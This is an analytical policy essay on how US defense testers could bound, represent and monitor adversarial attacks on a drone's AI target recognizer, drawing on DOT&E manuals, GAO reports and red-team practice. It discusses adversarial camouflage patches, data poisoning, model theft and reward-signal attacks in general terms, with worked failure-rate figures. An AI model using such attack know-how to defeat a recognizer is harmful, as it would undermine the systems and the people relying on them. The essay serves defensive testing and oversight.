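Intelligence agencies already know how to look for missing drones, deliveries of equipment and changes in a vehicle's appearance. But meeting one of these conditions doesn't show that the recognizer fails. An opponent might paint its tanks in an elaborate pattern that has no effect, and the program would get a false alarm. Corrupted training data would meet none of the three conditions, so the program would need a separate parameter for its suppliers. Evidence of such tampering is also hard to find.

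One such parameter could serve several programs. The 2020 instruction has the Department's top acquisition official submit cross-service CIPs for the intelligence agencies to monitor. If three services bought recognizers adapted from the same general-purpose model, the theft of that model would matter to all three.

### What the limits are worth in numbers

A recognizer can do well inside its bound and badly outside it, so its overall performance depends on how often the opponent goes outside. Let *a* be the failure rate in attacks inside the bound, *b* the rate in attacks outside it, and *q* the probability that an attack is outside. The overall failure rate under attack, *P*, is

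$$P = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

Suppose the recognizer fails in 4 percent of attacks inside the bound and 60 percent of attacks outside it. Suppose also that analysts put the chance that the opponent exceeds the bound at 15 percent when the drone enters service and 50 percent ten years later.

| Case | Failure inside the bound | Chance of exceeding the bound | Overall failure under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
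| Entry into service | 4% | 15% | 12.4% |
| Ten years later | 4% | 50% | 32% |
| Ten years later, with half as many failures inside the bound | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Ten years later, with a smaller chance of exceeding the bound | 4% | 30% | 20.8% |

The drone is the same in both rows, but its failure rate rises from about one attack in eight in the first to nearly one in three in the second. Halving the failures inside the bound would lower the second rate by only 1 percentage point, and even a recognizer that never failed inside the bound would still fail in 30 percent of attacks. Cutting the chance that the opponent exceeds the bound from 50 to 30 percent would lower the rate by about 11 points.

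A program can't get that benefit by changing the document alone. Suppose it rewrote the bound to include some of the attacks that used to lie outside, so that *q* fell from 50 to 30 percent, but left the recognizer unchanged. Those attacks would still succeed 60 percent of the time, so the failure rate inside the wider bound would rise from 4 to 20 percent, and the overall rate would still be 32 percent. To gain the 11 points, engineers have to improve the recognizer until it fails in only 4 percent of attacks inside the wider bound.

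Engineers might also reduce failures outside the bound by having the drone compare its camera image with a thermal one and refer the decision to an operator when the two disagree. If this lowered *b* from 60 to 40 percent, the later figure would fall to 22 percent. An acceptance test run only inside the bound would not measure this improvement.

The average can also mislead a commander. If the 50 percent means that the opponent exceeds the bound in half of its attacks, the recognizer will fail about 32 percent of the time. But it may mean that analysts can't tell whether the opponent has a better method. The failure rate would then be either 4 or 60 percent, and a plan that allowed for 32 percent would be wrong in both cases.

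### When the probabilities are guesses

Skeptics will object that nobody knows *q*. No record exists of opponents exceeding adversary bounds for learned components, and analysts have rarely scored ten-year forecasts. A figure of 50 percent may be a compromise reached in a meeting, yet it can look like a measurement in a briefing. The office that wants its system approved also has a strong incentive to prefer a low figure.

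This objection is right about the 32 percent, which no program should present as a prediction. It is weaker against the comparison in the table. Halving the failures inside the bound lowers the overall rate by 0.02 × (1 − *q*). Reducing *q* by two-fifths, as in the fall from 50 to 30 percent, lowers it by 0.4 × 0.56 × *q*, where 0.56 is the gap between the two failure rates. The gains are equal when *q* is about 8 percent, so an engineer choosing between the two improvements only needs to know whether *q* is above or below that value.

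The figure of 60 percent is harder to defend. Attacks outside the bound range from slightly larger patches to a thief replacing the model, and no one can average over all of them. Testers can measure the failure rate for particular attacks outside the bound, but not *b* itself, so a program may prefer methods that don't need the probabilities.

One method is to write several bounds of increasing severity and report a result for each. In the mildest, the opponent might have nets, paint and tires but no knowledge of the model. In the second, it would have the limits in the table of fields. In the most severe, it could corrupt data and use coverings that deceive the camera and the thermal sensor together. A commander might see that the recognizer failed in 2 percent of passes against the first opponent, 4 percent against the second and 35 percent against the third, and combine those results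 with the latest intelligence. The test results would still be useful if the estimate of the opponent changed.

But testing against several bounds takes many more flights. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 4 percent, a team needs 74 passes without a failure, because 0.96⁷⁴ is just under 0.05. Testing three bounds to that standard would take 222 passes. A recognizer with a true failure rate of 2 percent, half the limit, would get through 74 passes without a failure only about 22 percent of the time, so the team would usually have to fly more. And 74 passes over one pattern would be weak evidence about any other pattern. The bounds also might not be in order of difficulty, since a recognizer trained against computed patterns might still miss an aircraft covered in tires.

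Testers can instead increase the severity until the system fails. They might cover 10 percent of the visible area, then 20, then 30, redesigning the pattern each time, and plot the failure rate at each step. If the rate climbs slowly, a small error in the intelligence forecast matters little. If it jumps from 5 to 70 percent between 30 and 40 percent coverage, it is dangerous to set the bound at a forecast of 30 percent. The methods listed in the 2025 guidebook include automated boundary testing, which searches for the conditions at which behavior changes.

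It's harder to do this for all six fields at once. With five levels of severity in each, testers would face 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The 2024 test manual mentions combinatorial testing, which covers the interactions between a few factors at a time, as one of the techniques operational tests can use. Here, 25 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pairing of levels from any two fields, but they could miss a failure that needs three conditions together. Testers can fly some combinations and simulate others, although they would still have to train extra models to test the supply-chain changes.

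### How large a margin

The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction already requires a margin. When a program asks companies to bid, it has to compare the threat with its own requirements and turn them into engineering specifications that "exceed threat parameters". This is simple for the missile in the earlier example. If analysts expect armor 800 millimeters thick, the specification calls for a missile that can pierce more than that, perhaps 900. This clause doesn't set the size of the margin, so a specification of 801 millimeters would comply.

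For a drone's recognizer, the rule of testing beyond the assessed threat can apply only to fields that contain a quantity. The program can require resistance to patterns that cover 40 percent of the visible area when analysts expect 30, or assume that the opponent adapts in 60 days instead of 90. It can't go beyond an opponent with full knowledge of the model, and it can't add a margin to a list of goals. The margin also protects the drone only against stronger versions of attacks the program has already considered.

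The 2025 patch experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a small margin above the forecast patch size would not be enough. The defense they tested lost its advantage once the patches reached one and a half times the usual size. A program that tested with a 10 percent margin could have missed this, while a 50 percent margin would have revealed it. The specification would also have to state whether the margin applies to length or area. A patch that is 50 percent longer and wider covers 125 percent more area, so two contractors could interpret the same margin differently.

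Even the 50 percent margin would have helped only if the tester had also designed the patches to beat the defense, because a margin in one field doesn't make up for an entry in another that assumes too weak an adversary.

A margin does not help if the bound uses the wrong unit. One of the defended models that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested had learned to resist small changes to every pixel, but adversarial clothes still defeated it. Doubling the pixel limit would have looked like a 100 percent margin, but the bound would still have described an attacker who alters image files, while the attacker in the experiment changed clothes.

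In the 2026 German camouflage study, giving a pattern the wrong colors largely cancelled its effect. A test team that prints its patterns badly could therefore conclude that a recognizer is robust when it succeeded only because the colors were wrong. If analysts can't say how well the opponent will print by 2042, the cautious assumption is near-perfect color, and the team should check the printed material under the drone's own camera before the trial. That check also gives the program a record of how faithfully its test reproduced the attack.

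These experiments tested software that finds people, and the German team applied its patterns to clothing in images. They can show that a defense may fail abruptly past a certain limit and that the choice of attack matters, but their percentages don't carry over to tanks seen from a drone. The program would have to find that limit with its own camera and model, preferably in developmental tests, while engineers can still change the design.

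A larger margin also has drawbacks. The drone may need a second sensor, which adds weight and shortens its flights. Developers may have to set the recognizer to report more doubtful objects, which would send operators more false alarms. Secrecy is also a problem. A company can't design to a specification it hasn't seen, but an opponent who read that the recognizer must resist patterns covering 40 percent of a tank could infer that it should try covering 60. The program would have to keep the figures out of any public request for bids, so smaller companies without security clearances might be unable to compete.

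## Representing the adversary in the test

Once a program has written its adversary bound, testers have to build an opponent that fits it. For the drone's recognizer, they would need coverings to put on tanks, corrupted images to add to the training data, and people to play enemy crews and programmers. Testers call whatever stands in for the enemy a threat representation. It may be a captured weapon, an imitation (a surrogate), a simulation or a scripted event.

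### How a threat gets into the test plan

The program manager sets up an integrated test team when the program begins. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction on operational and live fire testing, its members include users, AI experts, and representatives of the intelligence community and the operational test agency, the service body that will run the operational tests. DOT&E also joins if the program is on its oversight list. In a mission-based risk assessment, the team lists the functions the mission depends on, works out how an opponent could attack each one, and recommends what to test.

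The results feed into the test and evaluation master plan (TEMP), where the program manager and the testers agree on what to test, when, and at what cost. The Department of Defense manual *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires the people who write these plans to "describe and justify" the threats the system will face in testing and to refer to the VOLT report "or equivalent threat intelligence products". A reviewer can therefore compare the threat report with the plan and ask why an attack in one is missing from the other. The check is weaker for a program that has no VOLT report, because that wording doesn't require anyone to have validated the substitute.

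The plan must also list any surrogates for the real threat, the resources needed to approve them, and their limitations. Approval starts with validation, a technical and operational comparison of the surrogate with the real threat, which DOT&E's *Threat Representation* assigns to each service. The second step is accreditation, an official decision that the surrogate is good enough for a particular use. The program manager must ensure that surrogates are ready and accredited early. Another manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), directs the live fire testers to ask an intelligence organization to help set the criteria.

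DOT&E monitors the comparison and approves the use of every stand-in through the test plan. For programs on its oversight list, operational and live fire testing can't start until DOT&E has approved the plan. For other programs, the milestone decision authority approves the master plan.

Validating a stand-in shows only that it matches the intelligence. It does not validate the threat report itself, so a flawless copy of a badly forecast weapon would pass.

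Preparing a stand-in also takes time, which conflicts with the Department's requirement that tests use the latest intelligence. Suppose a service needs a year to design and print the drone's test coverings and six months to compare them with the threat report. For a test at the start of 2031, it would have to begin by the middle of 2029. If the intelligence centers revised their estimate of foreign camouflage in 2030, the revision would come too late for the first batch. A program could pay for a second batch, but it would have to budget for it before knowing whether the estimate would change.

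### Real weapons, imitations and scripts

In its guidance, DOT&E ranks stand-ins for tests of space systems in order of preference. It also tells testers to drop the widespread assumption that satellites will operate in a peaceful environment. The table applies the same ranking to the drone, which is not a space system, using invented examples.

| Order of preference | What testers might use for the drone's recognizer |
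|---|---|
| Actual threat system | a covering taken from an enemy tank |
| Accredited surrogate | a covering printed to match the analysts' description |
| Accredited simulation | a pattern that a computer adds to video of a bare tank |
| White card or other artificial stimulus | a controller tells the crew that the recognizer has missed a tank |

The services should try to buy or build the actual threat before the test. They may substitute a surrogate if using the actual threat would be impractical, break US policy or create unacceptable risks. Simulation is the next choice, and white cards, with which a controller declares that something has happened, are a last resort.

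The gap between the third and fourth steps is especially wide for a recognizer. A white card can show whether the crew notices that something is wrong and switches to another sensor. It doesn't test the recognizer, because the controller has already decided the outcome. A plan that used only white cards would test only the operators, even if it listed "adversarial attack".

Simulation is more useful, but somebody has to show that it agrees with reality. The Department's 2024 instruction requires a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in simulation results, and a few live flights allow only a very rough estimate. If the recognizer misses the tank in 4 of 40 live passes, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent. The flights would then be consistent with a simulation that predicted 5 percent or one that predicted 20 percent. Running the simulation a million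 times would make its own figure very precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about whether it matches the live result.

DOT&E's guidance on space systems also bars testers from excluding a threat just because a satellite's designers never planned for it. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, ties tests of an AI's robustness to its design requirements, so a drone program whose requirements covered only printed patterns could ignore car tires. Under the rule for space systems, testers would include the tires if the threat assessment did, and the test report would show the result.

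Operational testers apply the rule because they are trying to find out whether the system will work in a war, though it can seem unfair to a contractor who built what the government ordered. A failure caused by tires would matter to the crews whoever was to blame. The Department could pay the contractor in full and still decide not to field the drone until it had a fix.

The guidance recommends that one officer command the opposing force and plan its attacks as a coherent whole. The Red commander's combined deception at Zhurihe suggests that this would matter for counter-AI too. A test that tried decoys and radio noise separately would miss the effect of using them together.

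### The manuals of December 2024

On December 9, 2024, DOT&E reissued most of its rules as one instruction with a set of manuals. The manual on test plans cancelled the guidebook that DOT&E had last updated in January 2017. The *Threat Representation* guidance appears to come from that guidebook, since it links to the guidebook's examples. It also refers to System Threat Assessment Reports, which VOLT reports have since replaced. It is therefore unclear whether the guidance still applies, although the new manuals keep much of its substance. Plans must still refer to threat intelligence, provide for accrediting surrogates and state their limitations.

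It is less clear which order of preference applies to space systems. The guidance cites a March 2016 DOT&E memorandum on threat representation in space tests, which may still apply because the manuals on test plans and on survivability do not list it among the documents they cancel. The manual on survivability keeps the general preference for live threats, allows accredited simulation in place of live tests, and lets testers simulate an attack's effects "if required".

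DoDI 5000.98 and its manuals seem to be in force in 2026. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still offered them in July, and the Defense Acquisition University's change log shows no amendment to the instruction up to April. The manual on test plans is partly out of date, because it requires major programs to include their requirements from JCIDS, a process that the Department replaced in January 2026. The instruction also appears to cite the wrong manual for AI-enabled systems. It refers testers to Manual 5000.97, but the AI manual issued on the same day is 5000.101.

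### What the AI manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) makes adversarial attacks optional in tests of the model itself but requires them in live fire testing. Live fire testing exposes a system to realistic attack to see whether it survives, and the Department now applies it to cyber and electronic attacks as well as explosives. For AI-enabled systems, live fire tests "must" include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction.

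The manual's glossary makes one of these requirements hard to follow because of how it defines "extraction". NIST and most researchers use the term for attacks that steal a model or the data behind it. The glossary defines it as retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques, which describes much ordinary data analysis. A test team that relied on this definition could meet the requirement without checking whether an opponent could copy the drone's model.

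The manual is more helpful on access. Testers work with the program manager to write contracts that give the test team the developer's training data, the model's design and its trained parameters. The team can then follow Kerckhoffs' principle and play a fully informed opponent.

The manual does not name a validated threat report or tie the attacks to one, and its list of references omits the 2020 instruction on acquisition intelligence. However, plans for AI-enabled systems must also follow the manual on test plans, which requires the reference to a VOLT report or an equivalent. They must also follow the 2024 instruction, under which the program manager focuses testing on "emerging or future projected threats" in line with the 2020 instruction, the source of the IOC+10 rule.

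This indirect route works if the VOLT report covers counter-AI. If it doesn't, the drone's testers still have to stage evasion and poisoning attacks, but without an official estimate of how strong to make them. They could use last year's research papers or whatever software the team already owns, and either would satisfy the live fire requirement. Under the survivability manual, a risk assessment that lacks details of a specific threat should consider "categories or families of threats". The testers could use this to justify testing against a family such as printed coverings, but they would still have to choose the colors and coverage themselves.

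The manual excludes reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error from a reward signal) and generative AI. A drone that used reinforcement learning to plan its flight path would still have to pass operational tests under the general instruction, which cover the full range of expected threats, but its testers would have no binding list of attacks on the AI. Chinese officers writing in *PLA Daily* have proposed an attack on this kind of AI, which would upset the reward signals that steer an opponent's software.

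### Validating an attack that nobody has captured

Engineers can measure the frequency, power and pulses of an American-built transmitter that imitates a foreign radar, and compare them with recorded signals from the original. This comparison doesn't require the American aircraft that the transmitter will later be used to test.

Engineers can measure the colors and warmth of a covering meant to fool a recognizer, and how much of the tank it hides, but how well it works as an attack depends on the model it is used against. If no American agency has a foreign example, the intelligence may be only a phrase such as "tailored camouflage". Thousands of patterns would fit that phrase, and a military service could truthfully report that any of them matched the threat.

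If the drone finds 88 percent of covered tanks, its recognizer may be robust or the covering may be poor. Testers can partly separate the two explanations by testing an ordinary recognizer, with no special protection, on the same coverings. If it finds 95 percent of bare tanks but only 30 percent of covered ones, the covering is clearly an effective attack, and the drone has resisted it. If the ordinary recognizer also finds 90 percent of the covered tanks, the test has shown very little about the drone's robustness.

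This control doesn't show that the drone would resist a pattern designed specifically against it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of enlarged patch. Both were designed to fool such detectors, so both would probably have passed the control, but only one overcame the defense. The test team therefore also has to redesign its attack against the drone's own model.

Another approach is to validate the attacker instead of the covering. The program gives a team the knowledge, tools, money and time that the bound allows, then tests whatever the team produces. Intelligence is better suited to supporting these limits because analysts can estimate how many months a foreign laboratory would have, even if they never see a foreign pattern. PLA procurement notices give some idea of the pace.

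This method's weakness is that the result depends on who is on the team. A program could reduce the risk by having two teams work separately under the same limits. If one team's coverings hid the tank in 5 percent of passes and the other's in 40 percent, results under those limits clearly depend heavily on skill. The program should plan on 40 percent, because the opponent may have a team at least as good as the better one. Similar results from the two teams would be only mildly reassuring, since American engineers who read the same papers may overlook the same technique.

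A stand-in for the adversary can also be too strong. American testers who have the model's parameters can design a pattern that an opponent without them could not. Reviewers who compared that pattern strictly with the threat report might reject it as unrealistic. It would still be useful as a worst case, provided the plan states that the testers' knowledge of the model is an assumption, not an estimate of what the enemy knows. Otherwise a commander could mistake the test's failure rate for a forecast.

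Attacks on training data pose a different problem. Corrupted images are only files, so testers can reproduce the technique very closely without a captured example. But testing can't confirm whether the opponent could get those files into a supplier's dataset. Counterintelligence officers and the people who inspect the supplier have to judge that.

### What cyber testers already do

Cyber testing is the closest precedent in practice, because its testers also have to imitate an opponent who adapts and whose best methods are secret. The Department of Defense's manual on survivability divides this testing into two kinds. In a cooperative test, the system's owner and the testers agree on the conditions and look for weaknesses together. In an adversarial test, a team imitates the enemy while a military unit uses the system on a realistic mission and its defenders try to respond.

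A cyber red team plays the enemy, with authorization to attack American systems as a foreign opponent would. In operational tests it must represent the opponent's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". The word "validated" ties its behavior to intelligence, at least on paper. The manual also requires testers to simulate an outsider with no access, someone with access to the network but not the equipment, and someone with access to both, unless a case doesn't apply. The plan lists the techniques and tools the team will use. Red teams must meet the standards of a separate Department instruction, and those that work on the Department's networks must be certified by the National Security Agency.

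These rules match a test team to a threat by access and plan of attack, which are easier to match than skill. In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on cyber tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Test teams routinely found serious weaknesses. They took control of systems with relatively simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of basic faults such as poorly managed passwords. GAO warned that the tests were limited in scope and sophistication, so the Department did not know how many weaknesses its weapons had.

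The 2018 report shows what testing against a modest attacker can and can't establish. If a simple attack succeeds, the system has failed, and a more skilled opponent would presumably do at least as well. But testers would learn little about how a drone would fare against a skilled opponent from seeing it resist a few patterns from a public software library.

Two independent teams can give a rough idea of how much they have both missed. The method comes from ecologists, who use it to count animals. If one team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *m* of the flaws are the same, the estimated total is

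$$N=\frac{a\,b}{m}$$

If one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out flaws that need a foreign service's secret tools.

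The Department has since tightened the planning rules. The survivability manual incorporated DOT&E's April 2018 procedures for cyber tests. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department issued a further manual in March 2026 on cyber tests during development. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, lists six recurring steps for planning such tests, one of which is to examine current threat assessments. Using the threat assessment during development gives engineers time to fix what they find. None of these rules guarantees that a red team is as skilled as the best foreign attackers.

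Testers of AI could borrow much of this. In a cooperative test, the team would attack the recognizer in a laboratory with full access to the model. In an adversarial test, vehicles would carry the coverings developed in those attacks while a trained unit flew the drone. The AI manual requires AI experts on the integrated test team, but it has no equivalent of a certified red team. The company that built the recognizer can't easily take that role in operational tests, because contractors may take part only to the extent that they would help run or maintain the system in real operations.

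Cyber testers also have more freedom. Under their manual, planners should let them explore within the limits of safety and law. A team that adapts its attacks on a recognizer needs the same freedom, but the 2024 instruction could restrict it. Once a test has begun, the test lead can't depart from the approved plan without consulting the operational test agency, and DOT&E must agree to the change for programs it oversees. If the plan lists five patterns, using a sixth that the team designs after watching a day's flights is a deviation. A better plan would approve a procedure, such as allowing the team to redesign its patterns every week with stated tools.

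The precedent applies least well to the supply of examples. Foreign hackers attack American networks in peacetime and leave behind software that analysts can study, but an army with a covering that can defeat a recognizer has good reason to keep it in storage until a war starts.

### Fewer people to check the stand-ins

To approve stand-ins, DOT&E needs staff who can read the plans and question the services. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office then had 94 people, including 82 civilians. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days, although the office's leaders could request a review for contractors they thought necessary.

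Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by cutting staff at the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E. In a memorandum quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), he argued that redundant and nonessential functions were affecting the Department's ability to field the best systems quickly. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. A smaller DOT&E means less outside scrutiny of what the services choose to fly against, but not fewer flights or red teams, because the services run the tests themselves.

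A year later, GAO reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee operational and live fire testing of 173 weapon systems. With 45 people, the office would have about one for every four systems, compared with one for every two before the cut. Both ratios overstate coverage because some of the staff are administrative. The office did gain a technical director and a group for space and strategic warfare, which may help with tests of satellites.

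GAO's finding concerns the office's capacity and doesn't show that any particular test of an AI component got worse. But the cuts removed many of the office's action officers, who assess individual programs, along with its deputy directors in the senior civilian grade. Under the survivability manual, action officers and deputy directors approve the live fire tests of components and subsystems, and a recognizer is a component. Lower-ranking deputies may have taken over some of that work.

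The test rules also assume that DOT&E's people are available. If a test lead can't reach DOT&E's on-site representatives before a changed event, the lead may go ahead and inform the office afterwards. With fewer representatives, this is likely to happen more often, and the office would learn about a weakened attack only after the flights.

Some programs have left DOT&E's oversight. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that they include the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, with which the Army intends to augment or replace part of its Black Hawk helicopter fleet. When a program leaves the oversight list, the milestone decision authority approves its test plan in DOT&E's place. The official who decides whether the program may proceed therefore also decides whether its stand-in for the enemy is good enough. A drone bought by a faster route might also no longer need its own VOLT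 report, and could then lack a validated description of its opponent.

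## Watching for a threat that outgrows the bound

The drone's test results apply only while the real opponent stays within the adversary bound, but the drone may stay in service for 25 years. The Department relies on critical intelligence parameters (CIPs), the foreign performance thresholds listed in the VOLT report, to learn when an opponent has exceeded the bound.

### From a foreign advance to a decision

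The Department of the Air Force tasks its service intelligence centers with monitoring CIPs continuously, reviewing them in full from time to time, warning programs of a coming breach "as able", and notifying programs when a breach has happened.

Under the Department of Defense's 2020 instruction, the services must also plan and fund upgrades before a breach can occur. Suppose a foreign tank has 700 millimeters of armor, its makers add 20 millimeters a year, and the American missile's CIP is 800 millimeters. The breach is five years away, so if a new warhead takes four years to develop, the program has one year to start. If the warning came in the third year, the missile would be outmatched for two years, even if the warning was accurate.

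When a breach occurs, the program manager convenes the Configuration Steering Board, which reviews changes to a program's requirements and technical changes large enough to affect cost or schedule. The Air Force expects the board to meet once a year, but a program can hold an extra meeting. The program's intelligence analyst works with the manager on possible responses to present to the board. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also reviews breaches "as required" and recommends responses to the sponsors who asked for the system.

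These rules don't oblige anyone to fix the weapon. The manager has to convene the board "to address mitigating actions", and a board that considered an upgrade and rejected it as too expensive would have met that requirement. For weapons already in service, Air Force commands can request a modification when a new threat endangers the mission, and the command that maintains the weapon helps them justify it.

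The Air Force calls continuous monitoring "resource dependent", so a center with too few analysts may fall back on periodic reviews. Suppose it checks a parameter only every two years, the longest interval the Space Force allows between updates of a threat module. If a breach is equally likely at any time between checks, it would go unnoticed for 12 months on average. Waiting for the next annual board would add 6 months on average, and a fix might take 3 more, for a total of 21 months, 18 of them spent waiting. If the center noticed within a month and the board met a month later, the same fix would be ready in 5 months.

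### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York is the usual American example of a threat outgrowing a weapon's requirement. In the 1970s the Army wanted an armored gun to protect its tanks from low-flying aircraft and helicopters. Ford Aerospace built one with two 40-millimeter cannons on a tank chassis. Its effective range was roughly 4 kilometers, which was enough against Soviet helicopters whose missiles reached about 3. But a newer Soviet missile, which NATO called Spiral, reached about 5 kilometers, so a helicopter could attack the tanks from beyond the gun's reach. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

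Besides being outranged by the missile, the gun did poorly in tests, and Weinberger argued that the improvements still possible were not worth their cost. The program might have failed even if Soviet missiles had never improved. But the Spiral was already entering service in the late 1970s, so a CIP of 4 kilometers for helicopter missiles would have been breached before the Army chose Ford's design in 1981.

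No one needed access to the American gun to see that the threat outranged it, but the Army could do little about it because the guns and ammunition largely fixed the range. Engineers can retrain a recognizer fairly quickly, by contrast, but analysts may not be able to tell that it needs retraining.

### A breach for the drone's recognizer

The observable version of the drone's CIP is breached if the opponent obtains a drone or its model, covers more than 30 percent of the visible area of a battalion's tanks in both visible light and infrared, or changes its coverings within 90 days of a new release.

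Suppose that in 2036, four years after the drone enters service, satellite photographs show new nets on a battalion's tanks. Analysts can estimate how much of each tank the nets cover, but they need thermal images to judge the infrared part. If their estimate is 35 percent, give or take 10 points, they can't be sure that the opponent has passed the limit. The people who study foreign tanks may also work at a different center from the one that supports the drone, so someone has to connect the photographs with the drone's parameter.

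The center then has to decide whether to issue a breach notice. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) splits this decision into whether the foreign capability has breached the parameter and whether the breach will affect the program. The center could not tell whether the nets would affect the program without a trial against the current model, so it would probably have to report the effect as unknown in its first notice.

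The Air Force excludes counterintelligence assessments from the work of its intelligence centers and assigns counterintelligence to its Office of Special Investigations. The first report of a stolen model might therefore come from an investigator or a contractor's security staff, who may never have seen the drone's CIPs. Under the 2020 instruction, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviews both compromises of program information and CIP breaches, so the two kinds of report could be connected at his level. The program's own analyst could learn of a theft sooner by regularly asking the investigators.

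The program can estimate the risk of capture from its own losses. Suppose each drone that fails to return has a 2 percent chance of reaching the opponent intact, independently of the others. After *n* losses, the chance that the opponent has at least one is

$$1-0.98^{n}$$

This passes 50 percent at the 35th loss, and a program could then treat the condition as met without waiting for an intelligence report that may never come. If its testers had followed Kerckhoffs' principle and assumed from the start that the opponent had the model, their results would still hold. The capture would be a reason to expect tailored coverings soon and to bring forward the next release.

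The intelligence center may not have the information it needs to check the 90-day condition. Unless the program shares its release dates, analysts can't tell whether a new net appeared 80 or 200 days after a release.

### Restriction, retraining or a new test

A tactical restriction is the fastest response. Within days, commanders could order crews not to treat an area as free of tanks just because the recognizer has found none, or to confirm each target with the thermal camera. Commanders can give such orders without knowing how the nets work. But the orders give operators more work, and they protect troops only if something else can find the tanks. Confirming each target works better against decoys than against hidden tanks, because the recognizer has already drawn attention to the decoy.

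Retraining takes longer because developers need images of tanks under the new nets. A few satellite photographs won't look much like what the drone's camera sees at 3 kilometers, so developers would probably have to make copies of the net and film them, or add the pattern to existing images by computer. Once they have the copies, a new release might take one to four months. If the copies have the wrong colors, the model will learn to detect tanks under a net that the opponent doesn't use.

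A new operational test could take the longest. In the earlier example, designing, printing and validating the test coverings took 18 months. An opponent who can change its nets every 90 days could produce six designs in that time, and the test would only test the drone against the oldest. A test plan that already lets the team redesign its coverings would avoid some of this delay. The team's limits would then need a new check only when intelligence showed they were too low.

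These responses work best together. The restriction can begin at once and stay in place until a retrained model has passed at least a short test. Otherwise commanders might lift it because a new release has arrived, before anyone has shown that it solves the problem.

### What GAO found in 2016

All of this depends on the people who carry threat information to program offices. Congress required GAO to review their work, and GAO's 2016 report drew on interviews across the Department and a non-representative sample of six weapon programs. Officials told GAO that the threat reports of the time ran to several hundred pages, took up to nine months to produce, and often arrived after design work had begun. DIA had found that as much as 80 percent of their content was repetitive. Program managers mostly used the reports to meet a documentation requirement.

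The VOLT report was meant to fix this, and DIA produced one in three months in a trial for a radar aircraft program. But Army and Navy officials thought it would be a static online version of the old report and didn't know its modules would change. A program office that thought the same would have no reason to look for changes between milestones.

GAO made four recommendations, and the Department agreed with all of them. By late 2025, GAO had closed three as implemented:

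- It had asked for certifications that included required training for the people who support acquisition programs with intelligence. GAO accepted the 2020 instruction, which requires officials to provide training, as meeting the intent. The Air Force now gives analysts in designated posts 18 months to complete its certification, so a new analyst could have to handle a breach before finishing.
- It had asked DIA for a plan to communicate with the VOLT report's users. DIA presented the tool at three working-group meetings and made five updates to the threat library in response to comments.
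- It had asked the Department to assess whether programs needed another online tool for requesting intelligence. Trials showed too little value, and the Department canceled the tool.

The fourth, which remained open and partly addressed, matters most for a recognizer. GAO wanted the Department to rank its needs for intelligence mission data, the technical information about foreign equipment that weapons use to identify it. GAO warned that without a ranking, the agencies might process requests as they came in. The Department added a ranking requirement to several instructions in 2020 but had not yet revised the main directive on the subject. A drone program that urgently needed thermal images of a new net would compete with every other program for the same analysts and sensors.

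None of the recommendations concerned the monitoring of CIPs. GAO did not measure how quickly the centers noticed breaches, but its staffing figures give some idea of the resources. In July 2016 the four services had 386 positions for intelligence support to acquisition, 243 of them in the Air Force. The same nets could therefore get very different attention depending on which service owned the drone.

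### When software changes faster than the threat report

Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can test it. They note that the Navy updated the combat software of its Aegis warships at sea in 2024, and they cite a Defense Science Board study that found the gap between fielding and testing was widening. Schmidt and Guertin are both former directors of DOT&E.

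A drone program that released a new model every month could issue 24 versions between two editions of a threat module. Most of these releases' effects would fall outside the module, because it describes the opponent, and retraining a model does not change a foreign tank. But someone would have to check all 24 versions against anything that links the opponent to a particular version, such as a CIP that counts how often a camouflage net defeats the recognizer.

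The Department's software acquisition rules give program offices little help with this. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an invented AI program and an ordinary software program through the planning steps of the Department's software route. They checked whether guidance was explicit, partial or absent at each point where a program has to produce a document or make a decision. The route covered general cybersecurity and step-by-step delivery well, but gave weaker guidance, or none, on when to retrain a model, how to manage declining performance, and how to trace a model's history. Other Department guidance filled some of the gaps.

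Their study compares documents and does not follow real program offices, some of which may have good rules of their own. But it suggests that if a program has no written rule for when to retrain, its staff will argue about whether a breach notice matters when they have the least time to do so.

### Deciding in advance what triggers a new test

A program could avoid that argument by listing the triggers in its test plan. The table gives a possible list for the drone.

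| Event | Who would probably learn of it first | Possible first step |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tanks receive new coverings | photograph analysts at an intelligence center | fly a few passes over a rough copy |
| The opponent obtains a drone or the model | the unit that lost the drone, or a contractor's security staff | bring forward the next release |
| The recognizer misses more tanks in use | crews who find the tanks some other way | restrict its use and collect the images |
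| Developers finish a new model | the program office | run all stored attacks against it before release |
| An intelligence center revises a threat module | the program's intelligence analyst | compare each field of the bound with the new text |

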